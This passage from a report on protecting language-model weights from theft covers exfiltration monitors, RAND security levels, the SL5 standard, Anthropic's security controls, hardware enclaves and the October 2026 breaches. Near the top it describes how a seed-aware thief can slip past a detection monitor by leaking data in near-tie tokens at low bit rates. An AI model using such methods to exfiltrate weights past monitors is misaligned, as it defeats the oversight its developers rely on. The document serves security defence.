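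Rounding differences can help a careful thief avoid detection. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) describes a monitor that adds up weak evidence across many answers while limiting the chance of ever raising a false alarm. When the thief didn't know the seed, the monitor raised the alarm after a median of 6 to 14 answers, depending on the model. A thief who knew the seed could hide data only in the near-ties. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the monitor missed this thief in every test of 250 answers when the thief leaked up to 0.03 bits per token.

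At 0.03 bits per token, stealing a terabyte would take about 270 trillion tokens, while stealing the 34-megabyte set of LoRA updates would take about nine billion. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues likewise conclude that such low rates may sufficiently slow the theft of a whole model but don't prevent the theft of small secrets.

### Security standards in 2026

The usual vocabulary for weight security comes from RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, 2024). The report identifies 38 distinct methods of attack, according to a summary, also titled *Securing AI Model Weights*, from one co-author's company, Irregular. The report also defines five security levels, based on which attackers a system could probably stop.

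| Level | Attackers |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Leading state-level organisations in their standard operations |
| SL5 | The most capable of these organisations in their top-priority operations |

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, May 2026) turns the highest security level into 43 controls. It builds on NIST SP 800-53, the US government's general catalogue of security controls, and aims for SL5 by 2028 or 2029. This first version concentrates on buildings, hardware and staff, because developers have to plan those years ahead. The design physically limits the bandwidth out of the area that holds the weights, so the limit still works if an intruder takes over the software.

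A limit around a data centre protects only the copies of the weights inside it. In *Security*, a talk for FAR.AI, a co-author of the standard says that developers sometimes also keep weights on researchers' own computers, but expects this to become less common.

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it announced more than 100 security controls, including a rule that two people must authorise access to the weights. It also introduced "preliminary" limits on outgoing data, which it expected to lower until stealing the weights undetected would be very difficult. These controls belong to its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standard, which targets sophisticated attackers other than states. That month Anthropic also narrowed the standard so that it no longer covered any sophisticated insiders. Previously, it had left out only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state.

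GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* reports that Anthropic's 2026 policy still commits it to at least ASL-3 protection for models that reach its chemical and biological thresholds, whatever its competitors do. The essay *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that a promise to resist corporate espionage has to cover spies at Google, Microsoft and Amazon. These companies also supply Anthropic's computing power, so its weights can't be safer than their data centres.

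In October 2026, Anthropic reported that it had built a prototype that checks whether its live service's answers come from a particular set of weights. It also planned to run models in isolated environments "in the near future", although in May it had doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. It says it cannot guarantee any specific level of effectiveness against future attackers.

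Enclave mode on server graphics processors can protect every layer of a model with little slowdown, which makes it a better option than dividing the model between protected and exposed hardware. An intruder who controls the host computer, or an employee of the cloud company, would find only encrypted weights in memory. Rakin and colleagues noted that encrypted memory would have stopped their attack, but the enclaves of 2021 were too small and slow for large models. Enclaves don't stop someone with permission to load the weights from misusing them, or a flaw in the software inside from leaking them, so owners still need to limit outgoing data.

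### What the October intruders reached

In one of two security failures that became public in October 2026, an OpenAI engineer is charged with hiding a recording device in a conference room. According to The Korea Times' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026), OpenAI found no sign that the engineer had improperly accessed weights, source code or customer data.

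The security company Cathedral got into Anthropic through other companies' business software. TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours* reports that Cathedral reached sales, personnel and IT systems, including salary records, meeting transcripts and internal messages, but not source code or weights.

Infobae's *Hackearon a Anthropic en 12 horas* (2026) argues that the stronger protection around the models kept such intrusions out. But it reports that no intruder got close to a model, so that protection was hardly tested. The statements about weights also come from the companies.

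Conversations and messages can be valuable even to someone with no weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) applies the earlier framework to research know-how, some of which a person can pass on in a short conversation. A developer can keep weights in a few guarded places, but RAND points out that know-how is spread across code, documents and people's heads. Know-how could also make stolen weights more useful, since a thief who knows how the developer trained a model can more easily retrain a missing part.

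### The case for and against publishing part of a model

Publishing part of a model lets customers adapt the exposed layers without sharing their data. It also lets researchers study weights and hidden states, which they can't do through an ordinary query service. The withheld part can protect the owner's sales even if others could rebuild it. If rebuilding it takes expertise and thousands of processor-hours, most customers will find it easier to pay for the model.

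The main objection is that owners may trust the withheld part more than the evidence supports. TaylorMLP and ArrowCloak both withstood the attacks their designers tried, then failed against new ones. Withholding a first layer has been tested only against attacks with small budgets. An owner can't recall published weights, so the withheld part has to resist every later attack, including any that use related models the owner releases later.

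Partial publication also leaves less to steal. Suppose the owner of the one-terabyte model publishes everything except 2.5% of the weights, the share that Huang and colleagues withheld at the bottom of Llama2-70B. A thief would need to steal 25 gigabytes, which would take less than six hours to transfer out at 10 megabits a second, compared with nine days for the whole model. If the withheld part sits in enclaves on customers' machines, the thief doesn't have to break into the owner's data centre.

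The benefits of publishing part of a model can outweigh these risks when the worst outcome is lost revenue, because most customers would still pay even if a few attackers rebuilt the full model. The risks are much harder to justify when the full model would be dangerous in the wrong hands. One capable group could rebuild it and give it to everyone else, however hard it would be for an ordinary attacker to rebuild. The owner of such a model should publish part of it only if publishing all of it would be acceptable.
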